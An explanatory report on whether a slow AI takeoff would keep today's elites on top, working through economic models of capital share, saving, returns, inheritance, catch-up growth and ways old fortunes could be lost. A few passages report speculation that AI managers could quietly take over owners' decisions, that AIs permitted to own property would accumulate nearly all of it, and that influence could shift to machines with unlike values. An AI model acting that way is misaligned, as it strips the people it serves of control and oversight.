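# Would a slow AI takeoff keep today's elites on top? Wealth, early access to enhancement, and inequality

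## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A slow AI takeoff is a transition to artificial intelligence at or above human level that unfolds over years, with economic growth visibly speeding up before the largest changes. People who expect such a transition disagree about how it would affect inequality. Some think today's elites would stay on top because their property, connections and talent would carry over into the new economy. These elites would also be the first to buy enhancements, meaning any drug, device, genetic method or software that raises a person's abilities. Others expect the new economy to change who is at the top, or to make everyone so well off that it hardly matters who is there.

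Suppose a family has $50 million in 2026, mostly in shares and property, and twenty years later machines do nearly all the work that people are now paid to do. The grandchildren will be rich only if courts and governments keep honouring shares and title deeds from before the transition. The family also has to own the right assets, since a stake in a power station that feeds data centres may rise sharply in value while an office block empties. And taxes, spending, gifts and losses from bad investments have to stay below the returns.

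Even then, the answer depends on what "rich" means. Suppose the family spends nothing and its portfolio grows 15% a year after inflation, while the world's total wealth grows 20% a year (both rates are invented). After 20 years, the $50 million becomes about $818 million. Four grandchildren get roughly $205 million each, about four times what the whole family started with. But the family's share of world wealth has fallen by more than half, and each grandchild holds little more than a tenth of the share their grandparents had. The grandchildren are very rich by 2026 standards but may rank much lower than their grandparents did.

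### Slow, fast and biotech takeoff

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, describes "takeoff" as AI's passage from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff "fast" if it took minutes to days, "moderate" if it took months or years, and "slow" if it took decades or centuries. Most people who now talk of a slow takeoff mean something Bostrom would have called moderate. In this report, a slow takeoff takes years, while a fast one takes days, weeks or a few months, which is too quick for most people and institutions to react.

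Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test based on world output, the total value of what the world produces in a year. According to AI Impacts' account of the test, takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% growth a year, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one takes 100%. So if output grew at 19% a year for four years and then doubled in one, takeoff would be slow, and people would have had four years of very unusual growth in which to rearrange their affairs. If growth jumped straight from 3% to 100%, takeoff would be fast. Christiano expects a slow takeoff. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that somebody will build a slightly worse version of human-level AI before anybody builds human-level AI itself, and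 that the slightly worse version would already transform the world.

The word "slow" can still mislead. A post on the forum LessWrong, *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, points out that Christiano's "slow" means smooth, and that a smooth takeoff could well arrive sooner than an abrupt one. Another post, *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, raises a problem with measuring takeoff by economic output: AI could improve gradually for years while making up only a small part of the economy, and then quickly dominate it. This matters for who stays rich, because someone inside an AI company would then have years of warning, while someone watching the growth statistics would have almost none.

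*What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* measures takeoff differently, as the time between AI that can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. Its author gave about a 50% chance that this would take less than three years. The chance fell to about 30% when he measured from the automation of 20% of AI research to the automation of all of it. These forecasts are old, and they are now interesting mostly because the estimate changed so much when only the definition changed.

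A biotech takeoff is a period in which biological means of improving health, lifespan or ability advance much faster than before. It need not coincide with the AI takeoff. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in under a decade. In biology, the last century of progress included penicillin, the contraceptive pill and genetic engineering. The paper also predicts that progress would speed up more in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as computational biology, than in fields where experiments take time or money, such as drug development. If that is right, powerful software may be on sale well before powerful drugs are, and who owns much of the new wealth may already be settled by the time the drugs arrive.

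### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

Wealth concentration is the share of all wealth that the richest hold, whoever they are. Rank persistence is how much the same people or families stay at the top over time. Absolute living standards are what people can have, such as food, housing, medicine and years of healthy life. A forecast of one of these is little help in predicting the other two, as a toy world of five families shows. Their total wealth is 100 units in 2026 and 1,000 a generation later in each of three possible futures.

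| | 2026 | Frozen | Reshuffled | Levelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 40 | 400 | 100 | 240 |
| Family B | 30 | 300 | 60 | 220 |
| Family C | 15 | 150 | 40 | 200 |
| Family D | 10 | 100 | 600 | 180 |
| Family E | 5 | 50 | 200 | 160 |
| Richest family's share | 40% | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Intergenerational elasticity | – | 1.0 | −0.7 | 0.2 |

In the reshuffled future, wealth becomes much more concentrated and the order of the families changes. Family D rises from fourth place to first, and family A drops to third. The top share alone would show the rise in concentration but not the change in who holds the wealth. In the levelled future, every family keeps its place, but the gaps between them nearly vanish. In all three futures, every family is richer than it was in 2026, including those that fell in rank.

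The Gini coefficient in the table measures inequality on a scale from 0 (all equal) to 1 (one person has everything). It is the average difference in wealth between every possible pair of people, divided by twice the average wealth, or G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄), where n is the number of people, xᵢ is the wealth of person i and x̄ is the mean. (With only five families the maximum is 0.8; it approaches 1 as the population grows.) The coefficient doesn't depend on who holds which fortune, so it doesn't show that D and A have traded places. Multiplying or dividing everyone's wealth by ten also leaves G unchanged, because it measures only relative wealth.

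Intergenerational elasticity does follow families. It is the share of a parent's proportional advantage in income or wealth that the child has on average. Economists usually estimate it as the β in this equation:

ln(child's wealth) = α + β × ln(parent's wealth) + error

If β is 0.5, parents who are 10% richer than average have children who are about 5% richer than average. For large fortunes, multiplying the percentage by β is inaccurate, so the ratio of the family's wealth to typical wealth is raised to the power β instead. At β = 0.5, a family 100 times as rich as a typical one would have children about 10 times as rich as typical (100 to the power 0.5) and, if the same β held again, grandchildren about 3 times as rich. At β = 0.9, the grandchildren would still be around 42 times as rich. At β = 1, with no error term, every family keeps its relative wealth and its rank, as in the frozen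 column. β can also be low when no family changes rank, as in the levelled future, where it is only about 0.2.

The capital share is the part of national income paid to owners of assets rather than to workers. If a country earns 100 and pays 60 in wages, its capital share is 40%. Most people in this debate expect the capital share to climb towards 100% under full automation, where machines can do all economically valuable work and labour no longer limits production. That would be a disaster for anyone who owns no assets. But the capital share doesn't measure how concentrated wealth is. If every citizen held an equal stake in the machines, a country could have a capital share of 100% and a Gini coefficient of zero.

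### What might carry over

An elite is the group at the top of a society in wealth, status or influence. The three often go together, but a senior civil servant can have influence without a fortune, and a lottery winner has the reverse. In the United States, at least, the wealthy and the highly paid are increasingly the same people. Branko Milanović and Nils Gilman (2026), in *The End Of Upward Mobility*, count the Americans who are in the top tenth by salary, by income from capital and by total income. People in all three groups make up roughly 30% of the top tenth by total income, or 3% of the population, and the share has risen since the early 1980s. In Mexico the equivalent group is below 1% of the population. AI that replaced skilled labour would reduce these people's income from salaries and quite possibly raise their income from capital.

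A slow transition might preserve wealth because owners would have time to move their savings into AI companies, chips, energy and land before the fastest growth. It might preserve status because the people who now sit on boards, run ministries and know one another would still hold their positions while the rules of the new economy were being written. It might preserve the advantage of talent because able people would have some years to use AI better than others and to turn high earnings into property before earnings stopped mattering.

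Ability can already make people rich. Enhancement would also let rich people buy ability, which they can do only to a small extent today. A family that lost its edge in ability could then buy it back.

### How the debate began

Christiano made the underlying point in an early blog post, well before "permanent underclass" became a slogan. He observed that who owned what a thousand years ago has had little predictable effect on today's world, and that machine intelligence might change this because owners can keep control of machines in a way that nobody controls the next generation of people.

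The idea reached a much larger audience in December 2024, when the blogger L Rudolf L published *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. The essay claims that AI which replaces labour would give people who already hold capital a permanent advantage. Many readers took it as advice to save money or as a complaint about gaps between rich and poor, but L Rudolf L later added a note saying the main concern was that institutions would have less reason to care about people in general and existing powers would become more entrenched. The essay treats material comfort as a separate matter and grants that strong enough AI may provide plenty of it.

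Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied soon afterwards in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. In his summary of the argument, a short version of the frozen column, equally good AI investment advice gives everybody the same return, so every existing fortune grows at the same rate and nobody overtakes anybody.

In 2025 and 2026, "permanent underclass" became a slogan for this worry. *The Permanent Underclass Is Already Here*, an article in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, traces the phrase to a San Francisco in-joke that you have a certain number of months to escape the underclass, depending on when you expect AGI. Executives then began to talk in similar terms. According to City Journal, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that AI could leave people of lower cognitive ability in an unemployed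 or very badly paid underclass. A few weeks later, it reports, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, predicted that AI would fully automate most professional desk work within a year.

By May the writer Jasmine Sun had described the fear in the New York Times. City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* (2026) quotes her as saying many people in the industry believe there is a limited window in which to build wealth, after which "we will get frozen in our current class positions", with the rich commanding the machines and everyone else on welfare. Sun added that most economists and AI experts do not expect this. The word "underclass" is much older, and its earlier meanings had little to do with who owned the machines. Sun says Americans began using it widely in the 1960s, for factory workers whom automation had left behind. City Journal disputes that definition and prefers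 the one used in policy arguments of the 1980s, when the economist Isabel Sawhill listed joblessness, crime, drug abuse and illiteracy among the hallmarks of the underclass.

Most of the people worrying are not poor. Alexander, in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, says that the meme plays on the fears of well-off people in Silicon Valley who worry about being merely comfortable when only oligarchs will have a good time. City Journal describes young tech workers with good salaries who doubt that their jobs will last and envy friends at the big AI labs who have already made enough to retire. Their fear is about rank as much as money. Others in the debate have different fears. L Rudolf L worries about a static society where outsiders cannot rise, and about what happens to people in countries that capture none of the AI wealth. Amodei, as City Journal reports, warns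 about people who would struggle to earn a living at all. The Chinese finance commentators at 格隆 (2026), in *硅谷流传出一个恐怖概念* (roughly, "A terrifying concept is going around Silicon Valley"), ask why elites assume that only ordinary people will be hurt, when everyone might turn out to be equally useless.

### What evidence can show about something that has not happened

An economic model shows what follows from its assumptions. It can show that ranks could consistently stay frozen, and which assumption keeps them frozen, such as equal returns for every investor. Mathematics alone can't establish whether that assumption will hold in 2045.

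Historical records follow families through real upheavals, over longer periods than any experiment could. But human labour stayed valuable in every past upheaval, so a gifted newcomer could still work their way up and a ruined family could still go to work. The records are also more complete for families that survived than for those that vanished. Natural experiments, in which chance or a political decision gave wealth to some families or took it from them, provide better evidence of cause and effect because the winners and losers were otherwise alike. But they also took place in wage-based economies, and each shows the effect of a shock of one size in one place.

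Figures from the current AI boom are useful because they are about AI itself. They can show who has gained so far and how much those people owned beforehand. But many of the gains are valuations of companies that could still fail, and a lead in 2026 may matter little if the largest changes come later.

Studies of enhancements now on sale can show what a product costs, who buys it and how large its effect is. The effect of a weak product is poor evidence about the effect of a strong one, but buyers' habits might well carry over. In trials of AI tools, everyone in the treated group usually gets the same tool, so the trials can show whether weaker or stronger workers gain more from it, but not who would have obtained it on their own. Usage data partly fill that gap by showing who has adopted the tools, but they don't show how much those users benefited.

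## Economic models in which early wealth keeps its share

Christiano's blog post contains the simplest model in which old fortunes keep their share. In it, owners use resources to produce more resources. A factory's owner, for example, can use what it makes this year to build more factories next year. If every owner reinvests everything, the economy grows and everyone's share stays the same. A family with 1% of the world's resources still has 1% a century later, even if the total is a thousand times larger.

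An owner with wealth w who earns a return r and saves a fraction s of it will have w(1 + sr) a year later. Two fortunes stay in the same ratio as long as s and r are the same for both. Christiano lets the saving rate vary. Owners who spend part of their returns then slowly lose share to owners who reinvest everything, until the most patient hold nearly all the wealth and the shares settle again. By an owner he means a set of values more than a person, so a foundation that serves one cause for 200 years would count as a single, very patient owner.

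Christiano calls this model naive and says the evidence contradicts it. If it described the present, people who save nearly all their returns would dominate the economy, and they don't. He thinks this is mainly because the most important resource is people. A rich landowner could reinvest all his returns in land and mills and still have no claim on the ideas of his tenants' grandchildren, who might produce most of the later wealth.

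Machines are easier to keep, because a company that owns a robot can also own whatever the robot builds, including more robots. Christiano expected cheap machine intelligence to eventually push human wages below the cost of living. People would then affect production only by deciding how to use their property. In that case the naive model would be close to the truth, and whoever held resources shortly after human-level AI arrived might keep their share for a very long time. He found this plausible but far from certain, and thought the transition might first shift a lot of influence to new holders, possibly to machines with values unlike ours.

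### Why accumulating capital has corrected itself so far

Christiano's model leaves out wages. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the Stanford economist Trammell and the podcast host Patel, includes them. It starts from a 2013 argument by the French economist Thomas Piketty. He argued that because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until a war or a wasteful heir interrupts it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

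Trammell and Patel argue that Piketty is wrong about the past because capital needs labour. A worker gets a lot of use out of one hammer and very little out of a third. As hammers pile up, each one earns less for its owner, and workers, now relatively scarce, earn more. Trammell and Patel compare the owners of capital to a few people who own every oasis in a desert. Any one of them can gain by digging another, but if they all keep digging, the price of water eventually falls proportionally more than the quantity rises, and their combined income ends up lower than when they started.

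Economists say that capital and labour are gross complements when accumulating capital lowers the capital share in this way, and gross substitutes when accumulation raises it. A standard formula covers both cases, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight capital has. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily firms swap one input for the other when prices change. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 20% more machines per worker, σ is about 2. When competition makes firms pay each worker and each machine what it adds to output, the formula implies that

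income of owners ÷ income of workers = [a/(1 − a)] × (K/L)^ρ

Suppose the capital share is one third, so owners receive 50 cents for every dollar of wages, and capital then grows tenfold while the number of workers stays the same. If σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, so the 50 cents is divided by ten, to 5 cents, and the capital share falls to about 5%. If σ = 2, ρ is ½, so the 50 cents is multiplied by the square root of ten, to $1.58, and the capital share rises to about 61%.

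| After capital rises tenfold | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share (33% before) | 5% | 33% | 61% |
| Total output | 1.4 times | 2.2 times | 3.0 times |
| Total income of owners | 0.2 times | 2.2 times | 5.4 times |
| Total wages | 2.0 times | 2.2 times | 1.7 times |
| Income per unit of capital | 0.02 times | 0.22 times | 0.54 times |

In the left-hand column, the owners have ten times as much capital as before but only a fifth of their earlier income. Each owner gained by saving more, but their combined saving drove down the return on capital so far that their total income fell. In the right-hand column, the owners' income rises more than fivefold, and wages rise by about 70% even though workers' share of total income falls from 67% to 39%. The computer simulations in *Occupational Tasks, Automation* (2025) also show that wages and labour's share are not directly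 linked, and that policy can to a large extent move one without the other.

Most of the evidence puts σ below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong support for this, at least in the United States. They add that among the most technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Piketty had inferred a higher σ because the amount of capital and its share of income moved together over time. Rognlie (2014) objected in *A note on Piketty and diminishing returns to capital* that this inference treats the price of capital as constant, when rising prices were the main cause of the rise in the ratio of capital to income. He also pointed out that the standard estimates of σ count income that only replaces worn-out capital. Excluding that income brought them well below what Piketty had assumed.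 But the correction isn't guaranteed. The capital share in rich countries moved between 20% and 40% for most of recorded history, and Trammell and Patel note that it has lately reached 44% in American business outside farming.

### What full automation would change

An extra hammer is useless if there is nobody to swing it. If robots can swing hammers and also build more hammers and robots, extra capital is useful without extra workers. Full automation in Trammell and Patel's sense requires that machines are plentiful and can make every product, or a close enough substitute for it, but some jobs can remain. Capital and labour would then be gross substitutes, and capital's share of income would rise towards 100% as the machines multiplied.

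At that point the distribution of income would start to look like the distribution of wealth, which is much more unequal. The American Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If every household held its wealth in one index fund that owned all the capital in the country, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. Trammell and Patel expect it to go higher, because poorer households hold much of their wealth in houses, which are of little use in making chips or robots. Shares, and especially stakes in private AI companies, have fewer and richer owners. They use an income Gini of 0.95 as an illustration. The highest on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

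Inequality would stay at that level, whatever it was, if everyone faced the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return, and nobody suddenly lost wealth. This is Christiano's model with s and r equal for everyone, and it leads to the future of the five families, in which shares of wealth are very unequal and stay fixed.

Trammell and Patel think equal saving and equal returns are unlikely. Two families might start with the same fortune, with one saving 90% of its returns and the other 50%. If capital earns 5% a year, the first fortune grows 4.5% a year and the second 2.5%, and after 30 years the first is about 1.8 times as large. If capital earns 30%, they grow 27% and 15% a year, and after 30 years the first is about 20 times as large. The family that saves less is then still 66 times richer than when it started, but it has fallen behind the other, which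 is 1,300 times richer. The family that saves more spends less at first, but at a 30% return its yearly spending overtakes the other's after about 16 years, compared with 83 years at a 5% return.

Nobody knows whether returns would reach 30%. If they did, saving habits that barely affect a family's wealth rank over a generation today would decide it. Today, a child of the less thrifty family can also catch up by earning a good salary.

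Differences in returns compound in the same way. If two families reinvest everything and one earns 12% a year while the other earns 10%, the first has about 1.7 times as much after 30 years. Rich investors often earn more, since investigating a start-up costs about as much for a $10,000 stake as for a $10 million one. New firms also tend to grow fastest while they are private, when most of the public can't buy in. Trammell and Patel expect the advantage of rich investors to grow. A company whose value lies in secret technology is hard for small investors to judge, and it has less reason to sell shares to the public if a handful of people hold nearly all the money. They allow that AI could instead reduce this advantage by making such companies easier to value and small savings cheaper to pool. Even then, they would expect the gap between rich and poor investors to narrow rather than reverse.

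### Which of the rich would stay rich

Trammell and Patel predict that without heavy taxes on capital, "approximately everything will eventually belong to those who are wealthiest when the transition occurs", or to their heirs. But they add that the owners would be the members of that group who save the most and invest best for the long run, and that many of the others would drop out of it.

A family that saves almost everything can still lose its share of wealth by taking too much or too little risk. The Kelly rule, a formula for sizing bets, picks the amount that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. For example, suppose an investment each year either gains 100% or loses 60%, with equal chances, so that its average gain is 20%. A family that puts in everything and has one good year and one bad year ends up with 80% of what it began with, since 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. A family that puts in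 a third of its wealth each year, as the Kelly rule recommends here, ends the same two years about 7% ahead. A family that puts in nothing stays where it was. If all three save at the same rate and can buy the same investments, then over a long enough period nearly all the wealth will almost certainly belong to people who roughly follow the Kelly rule.

A family fortune can also be lost when an heir spends it all, which Trammell and Patel regard as one of the main limits on how long such fortunes have lasted. With full automation there would be no wages from which to rebuild, so one extravagant heir could end the family's position permanently. They expect wealthy families to respond by using trusts that pay descendants an income but stop them from spending the capital. AI might make these trusts harder to break. People now build up savings mostly from wages. Without wages, any child's wealth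 would depend on how much the parents had per child and how much of it they passed on.

Even on these assumptions, a high place in 2026 doesn't guarantee a high place later. Later shares depend on who is rich when machines take over production, which in a slow takeoff could be years away. Trammell and Patel advise people who are not yet among the very rich, but want their heirs to own a noticeable share of the future, to accumulate capital early, get into private AI firms and take unusually large risks, knowing that they will probably go bust.

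These results depend on humans still owning the machines and courts still honouring their claims. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi grants that the conclusion follows by basic mathematics once such unstated assumptions are made explicit, but he thinks several of them are absurd.

### Money that can buy talent

L Rudolf L's essay gives a different reason why outsiders would struggle, one that doesn't depend on saving rates. At present, exceptional ability is surprisingly hard to buy. Jeff Bezos's rocket company Blue Origin started two years before Elon Musk's SpaceX and had much better funding for most of its history, yet SpaceX has achieved far more. A century earlier, the Wright brothers, who ran a bicycle shop, beat Samuel Langley's well-funded attempt to build an aeroplane.

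An investor without much talent in a field finds it hard to recognise talent in others. Talent is also scarce, and many talented people care more about their own projects than about a salary. So the rich have to make deals with gifted outsiders, some of whom become rich themselves.

AI that outperformed the best human workers would free the rich from having to find talented people and share returns with them. Once one AI system had proved to be an excellent researcher, anyone with enough computing power could run copies of it, without giving them shares in the company or risking that they would leave to found a rival. An investment fund could start hundreds of companies without finding a human founder for any of them. Trammell and Patel reach the same conclusion by looking at existing fortunes. Founders and first employees now keep much of a new company's early growth, so the biggest investors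 of the past do not capture all of it. This turnover in wealth would end once the entrepreneurs were AI systems that families could own and bequeath.

If anyone can copy a brilliant worker, talent becomes cheap, which might help people without much money for a time. L Rudolf L says AI tools are making it easier to start a company with a small team, and he can imagine human founders doing well long after AI has automated most labour, as long as the AI still needs human direction. A slow takeoff could therefore allow upward mobility for some years before ending it. After that, a person with $10,000 and a fund with $10 billion could rent the same AI, but the fund could rent a million times as much of its time. L Rudolf L thinks politics would change least, because most people will probably want human politicians, and politicians write the rules about who may do the job.

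### Poor countries and catch-up growth

The same reasoning applies between countries, where it is more worrying because the people who lose out start out poor. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Their workers had little equipment, so each new machine or imported technique made a large difference.

The production function above shows how strong this pull can be. If two countries have the same technology and σ = 0.5, but the poor one has a tenth as much capital per worker, an extra machine adds 6.25 times as much to output there as in the rich one. Bad roads, weak courts and missing skills remove much of that advantage in practice, but a good deal of investment has still moved towards cheap labour. If machines worked without people, so that output was proportional to capital, an extra machine would add the same amount in both countries,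 and cheap labour would no longer be a reason to put it in the poor one.

According to Trammell and Patel, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 2021 that each country's income per person would stay roughly proportional to the capital it had per person at the start. A country that started ten times poorer would remain ten times poorer, although it might grow quickly in absolute terms.

Oil, minerals or sunny land might rescue some countries. American companies already build data centres in the Gulf states for their energy rather than their workforce. But payments for natural resources make up only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own a large part of the developing world's resources, including about half of South Africa's. Even if the poorest countries owned every mine and oilfield on Earth, resources alone probably wouldn't bring them more than 5% of world income for a long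 time.

### Would labour's share really fall to nothing?

Formal models mostly give similar results for full automation. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), Trammell and Korinek reviewed several strands of this research and found that fully automating production would robustly raise growth by a large amount and lower labour's share of income. These models describe how income divides between workers and owners. Extending the result from owners in general to particular families relies on Trammell and Patel's reasoning about saving, returns and heirs.

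In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income, perhaps to 70% or 80%, but thinks reaching 100% requires much stronger assumptions. Either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital must keep growing without limit. Capital keeps growing only while an additional machine earns enough to cover its depreciation and make saving worthwhile.

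That loss of value could be large for AI. A chip might lose 5% of its value a year to wear and another 20% to 30% because better chips come out. Albrecht takes 30% a year for the total and adds 3% for savers' impatience, so an additional machine must return at least 33% a year to be worth buying, however many machines already exist. He also points out that faster progress in AI lets it replace more human work but also raises this required return, because last year's AI becomes worthless sooner. A shortage of land or energy could also bring returns down, however good the robots were.

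Easy substitution alone isn't enough to keep the return on capital above that threshold. In the worked example with σ = 2, the return falls as machines accumulate but never drops below a third of its starting level, so it would have to start above 99% to stay above 33% forever. With σ = 5, it would only have to start above about 43%. Both figures assume that technology and the price of a machine stay fixed.

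Trammell and Patel had already accepted part of this. They say in their essay that rapid progress will probably make equipment lose value faster, and they cite an estimate of 30% a year for the graphics chips that run AI. They concede in a footnote that returns after depreciation will vanish unless capital can grow exponentially on its own. On 9 January 2026, the day after Albrecht's article appeared, they added a note defining full automation to include abundant capital. The note clarifies their position but doesn't answer Albrecht, who was asking whether capital would become that abundant.

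A better answer comes from estimates of how fast machines could reproduce. In Trammell's follow-up essay, *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026), capital (K) grows by sAK − δK each year. A is the number of robots that one robot can build in a year, s is the fraction of robots assigned to building robots, and δ is the fraction that wear out. The stock grows without limit if sA is greater than δ. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses American data on what each industry buys from the others to estimate the fastest growth that a fully automated economy could sustain. It estimates that such an economy could double in about a year, or in about two years with a moderate saving rate. Doubling every two years means growing 41% a year, which is above Albrecht's 33% hurdle, but the estimate assumes that technology doesn't otherwise improve, so it leaves out the obsolescence that makes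 up most of that hurdle.

Obsolescence also makes new machines cheaper, which Albrecht's 33% doesn't take into account. Suppose a chip costs $100 and rents for $40 a year, and next year an equally fast chip costs $70. The owner of the old chip has lost $30. But if that much computing still rents for $40, the next buyer earns 57% a year in rent instead of 40%. Falling prices would stop people from buying chips only if rents fell about as fast. Whether they would is an empirical question, and the answer seems to depend on how quickly people would run out of valuable things for machines to do.

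Which side is right matters a good deal to families, even though a capital share of 80% would already be extraordinary. In Albrecht's version, the economy eventually stops adding capital, and returns after depreciation settle at about 3% to 5%. Thrifty families would then pull ahead of the others slowly, as in the first of the two saving examples. Workers would still earn a fifth of all income, so a person without property could save some of their wages and move up the wealth distribution.

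Labour might also keep its value because people want some things from other people. Trammell's follow-up gives this possibility more weight than most models do. In his example, a person's satisfaction is 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)), where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human performances or services. Machine-made goods matter far more in this formula, and nobody needs the human ones. Yet with one unit of each, 9% of spending goes to labour. If labour stays at one unit, its share rises to 52% with five units of machine-made goods and 99% with ten, because people have had their fill of what machines make and will pay more only for human performances or services.

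Trammell doubts that spending on human work, such as music, will preserve labour's share of income. Musicians would compete for that money with beaches, patents and other scarce things, and with lawyers' software and weapons, which people buy to have more than an opponent. A concert also takes an evening, and the machine-made alternatives for that evening would keep improving. Above all, inventors would find new things for machines to make. He compares this to the original Coca-Cola, which fell from more than half of American soda sales in 1940 to less than a fifth now because other companies introduced many different drinks rather than more of a single rival. He admits that people still pay more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers. But even if labour keeps a share, most of it could go to a few stars, and outsiders would have about as narrow a way up as professional football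 offers.

The models also differ in how long the old correction would keep working before automation was complete. Jones and Tonetti (2026) built a model in which machines take over more and more of the tasks needed to produce goods and ideas, and fitted it to American data. Growth speeds up very slowly in the model because the tasks that people still do hold back the rest. If nine steps on an assembly line take a second each and the tenth takes an hour, speeding up the nine saves almost no time. Jones and Tonetti warn that the numbers in this early draft will change. If the main result holds, workers could keep much of their bargaining power, and new fortunes could keep displacing old ones, until automation is nearly complete.

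Some of this will be visible in economic statistics before it is complete. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* measures the share of the value of an industry's products that comes from capital at every stage of the supply chain, including making the parts and the machines that produce them. A robot factory that still depended on human miners and electricians would score well below 100% on this measure.

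## Why today's rich might lose their place, and what the speed of takeoff changes

The models in which the early rich keep their share of wealth assume that owners control their property, that governments protect it and that voters leave most of it alone. Any of these assumptions could fail. Skeptics have described at least six ways today's rich could lose their place, and a slow takeoff makes some of them more likely and others less likely.

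### Owners who no longer do anything

The essay *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* describes the economy of 2036 as a pyramid. AIs and robots at the base do all the work, and the state at the top enforces property rights. Between them is a very thin layer of people who own shares in the companies. These owners may still sit on boards, but the AIs make the decisions, and neither the machines nor the state depends on the owners for anything.

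Even today, a company's managers usually have more control over it than its shareholders do, because they know more about it and have more reason to care. AI managers would know still more and work much faster. Owners might spend years approving whatever their AIs recommended before noticing that they had stopped deciding anything. Something similar happened to Europe's landed aristocracies, which owned much of the capital and dominated parliaments when industrialisation began. Within two centuries, industrialists, managers and elected politicians had taken over most of their power, in several countries without a revolution.

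Owners who lose control may later lose their wealth too. Suppose the economy keeps doubling, and each time a fraction ℓ of the new wealth produced by old owners' property goes to newcomers, such as founders, managers or AI systems. After n doublings, the old owners' share of all wealth is (1 − ℓ/2)ⁿ of what it was. If half of the gain goes to newcomers, ten doublings leave the old owners with about 6% of their original share, though they are about 58 times as rich as when they started. If only 1% does, they keep about 95% of their original share. Fast growth therefore doesn't reduce old owners' share much unless a large part of the gain goes to newcomers.

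AI systems could be the newcomers only if they could own property. Zvi thinks that if the law lets them, they will end up with nearly all of it, because the best returns will go to AIs that pursue them. If the law doesn't, he expects AIs to struggle to make deals with one another, and an economy that depends on them may not work.

The best reply is that owners have never had to be useful. A five-year-old can own a building. Fund managers already trade with other people's money, and an AI could do the same without owning any of it. Owners might also keep more of the gains than they do now, since obedient AIs, unlike human founders and managers, wouldn't demand a share. Whether owners lose out in this way depends mainly on whether the AIs keep obeying them.

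### Losing property to whoever holds force

Obedient AIs could also make it easier to take owners' property. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* describes a war in which the government wants a company's planes and factories and the shareholders sue to keep them. The government arrests the shareholders, takes their shares, and replaces the board with generals and members of Congress. The AI running the company follows the new board and goes back to building missiles. Today a government that seizes companies suffers for it later, because investors and engineers who expect to lose what they make will work less or leave, whereas AIs would keep working as before.

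The essay assumes that rich people have little political power. Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, cites evidence that wealthy Americans already influence policy far more than the middle class or the poor. He also expects the leading AI companies to merge with the military and the intelligence agencies, since no government would leave new weapons of mass destruction in private hands. Their owners would then be close to the people giving the orders. A hotel owner would not have that protection, so a seizure might move wealth from one group of rich people to another.

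Governments can also take what they need without taking ownership. During the Second World War, Henry Ford's factories switched from cars to bombers, and his family still owned the company afterwards.

People who expect the rich to lose their property to armed men sometimes cite the senators of the western Roman Empire. In the fourth century, the richest senatorial families owned estates in several provinces, and imperial law tied many tenants to the land, though historians disagree about how strictly. But the senators had long left fighting to professional soldiers, many of whom came from outside the empire. By the early seventh century, kings and dukes of mostly Germanic descent ruled much of the west, and the Roman Senate had disappeared from the records.

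Many of the families outlasted the Senate. In Gaul, some kept their land for generations and took up careers in the Church. Gregory of Tours, a sixth-century bishop, came from one of these families and claimed that all but five of the earlier bishops of Tours were his relatives. In Italy, the senators Boethius and Cassiodorus held high office under the Gothic king Theodoric, though Theodoric had Boethius executed. A long war between the Goths and the eastern empire later ruined many of the other senatorial families there. The largest fortunes shrank everywhere, partly because a family in Italy could no longer collect rent from Africa once a hostile king ruled there. The senators took about two centuries to lose their supremacy, which gave the luckier families time to find other sources of influence.

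Elites who owe their position to skill are more exposed than landowners. Carvalho mentions the samurai, whose swordsmanship was no match for peasant conscripts with modern rifles. AI could similarly devalue the skills of lawyers and other professionals, who might resist. *When A.I. Comes for the Elites* warns that highly educated people know how to organise, and that a surplus of them helped to drive revolutions from 1848 to the Arab Spring. Robespierre, Lenin and Castro were all trained in law. A revolt by displaced professionals could threaten rich owners even if the army had no quarrel with those owners.

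### Value that moves to new bottlenecks

When AI makes one thing cheap, income moves to the owners of whatever is still scarce. If software can design a chip for a few dollars, people who own chip designs lose out to people who own chip factories or power stations. Robots might later make factories and power stations cheap too. A family could keep every share it owned in 2026, with the courts protecting its ownership, and still fall far down the wealth ranking.

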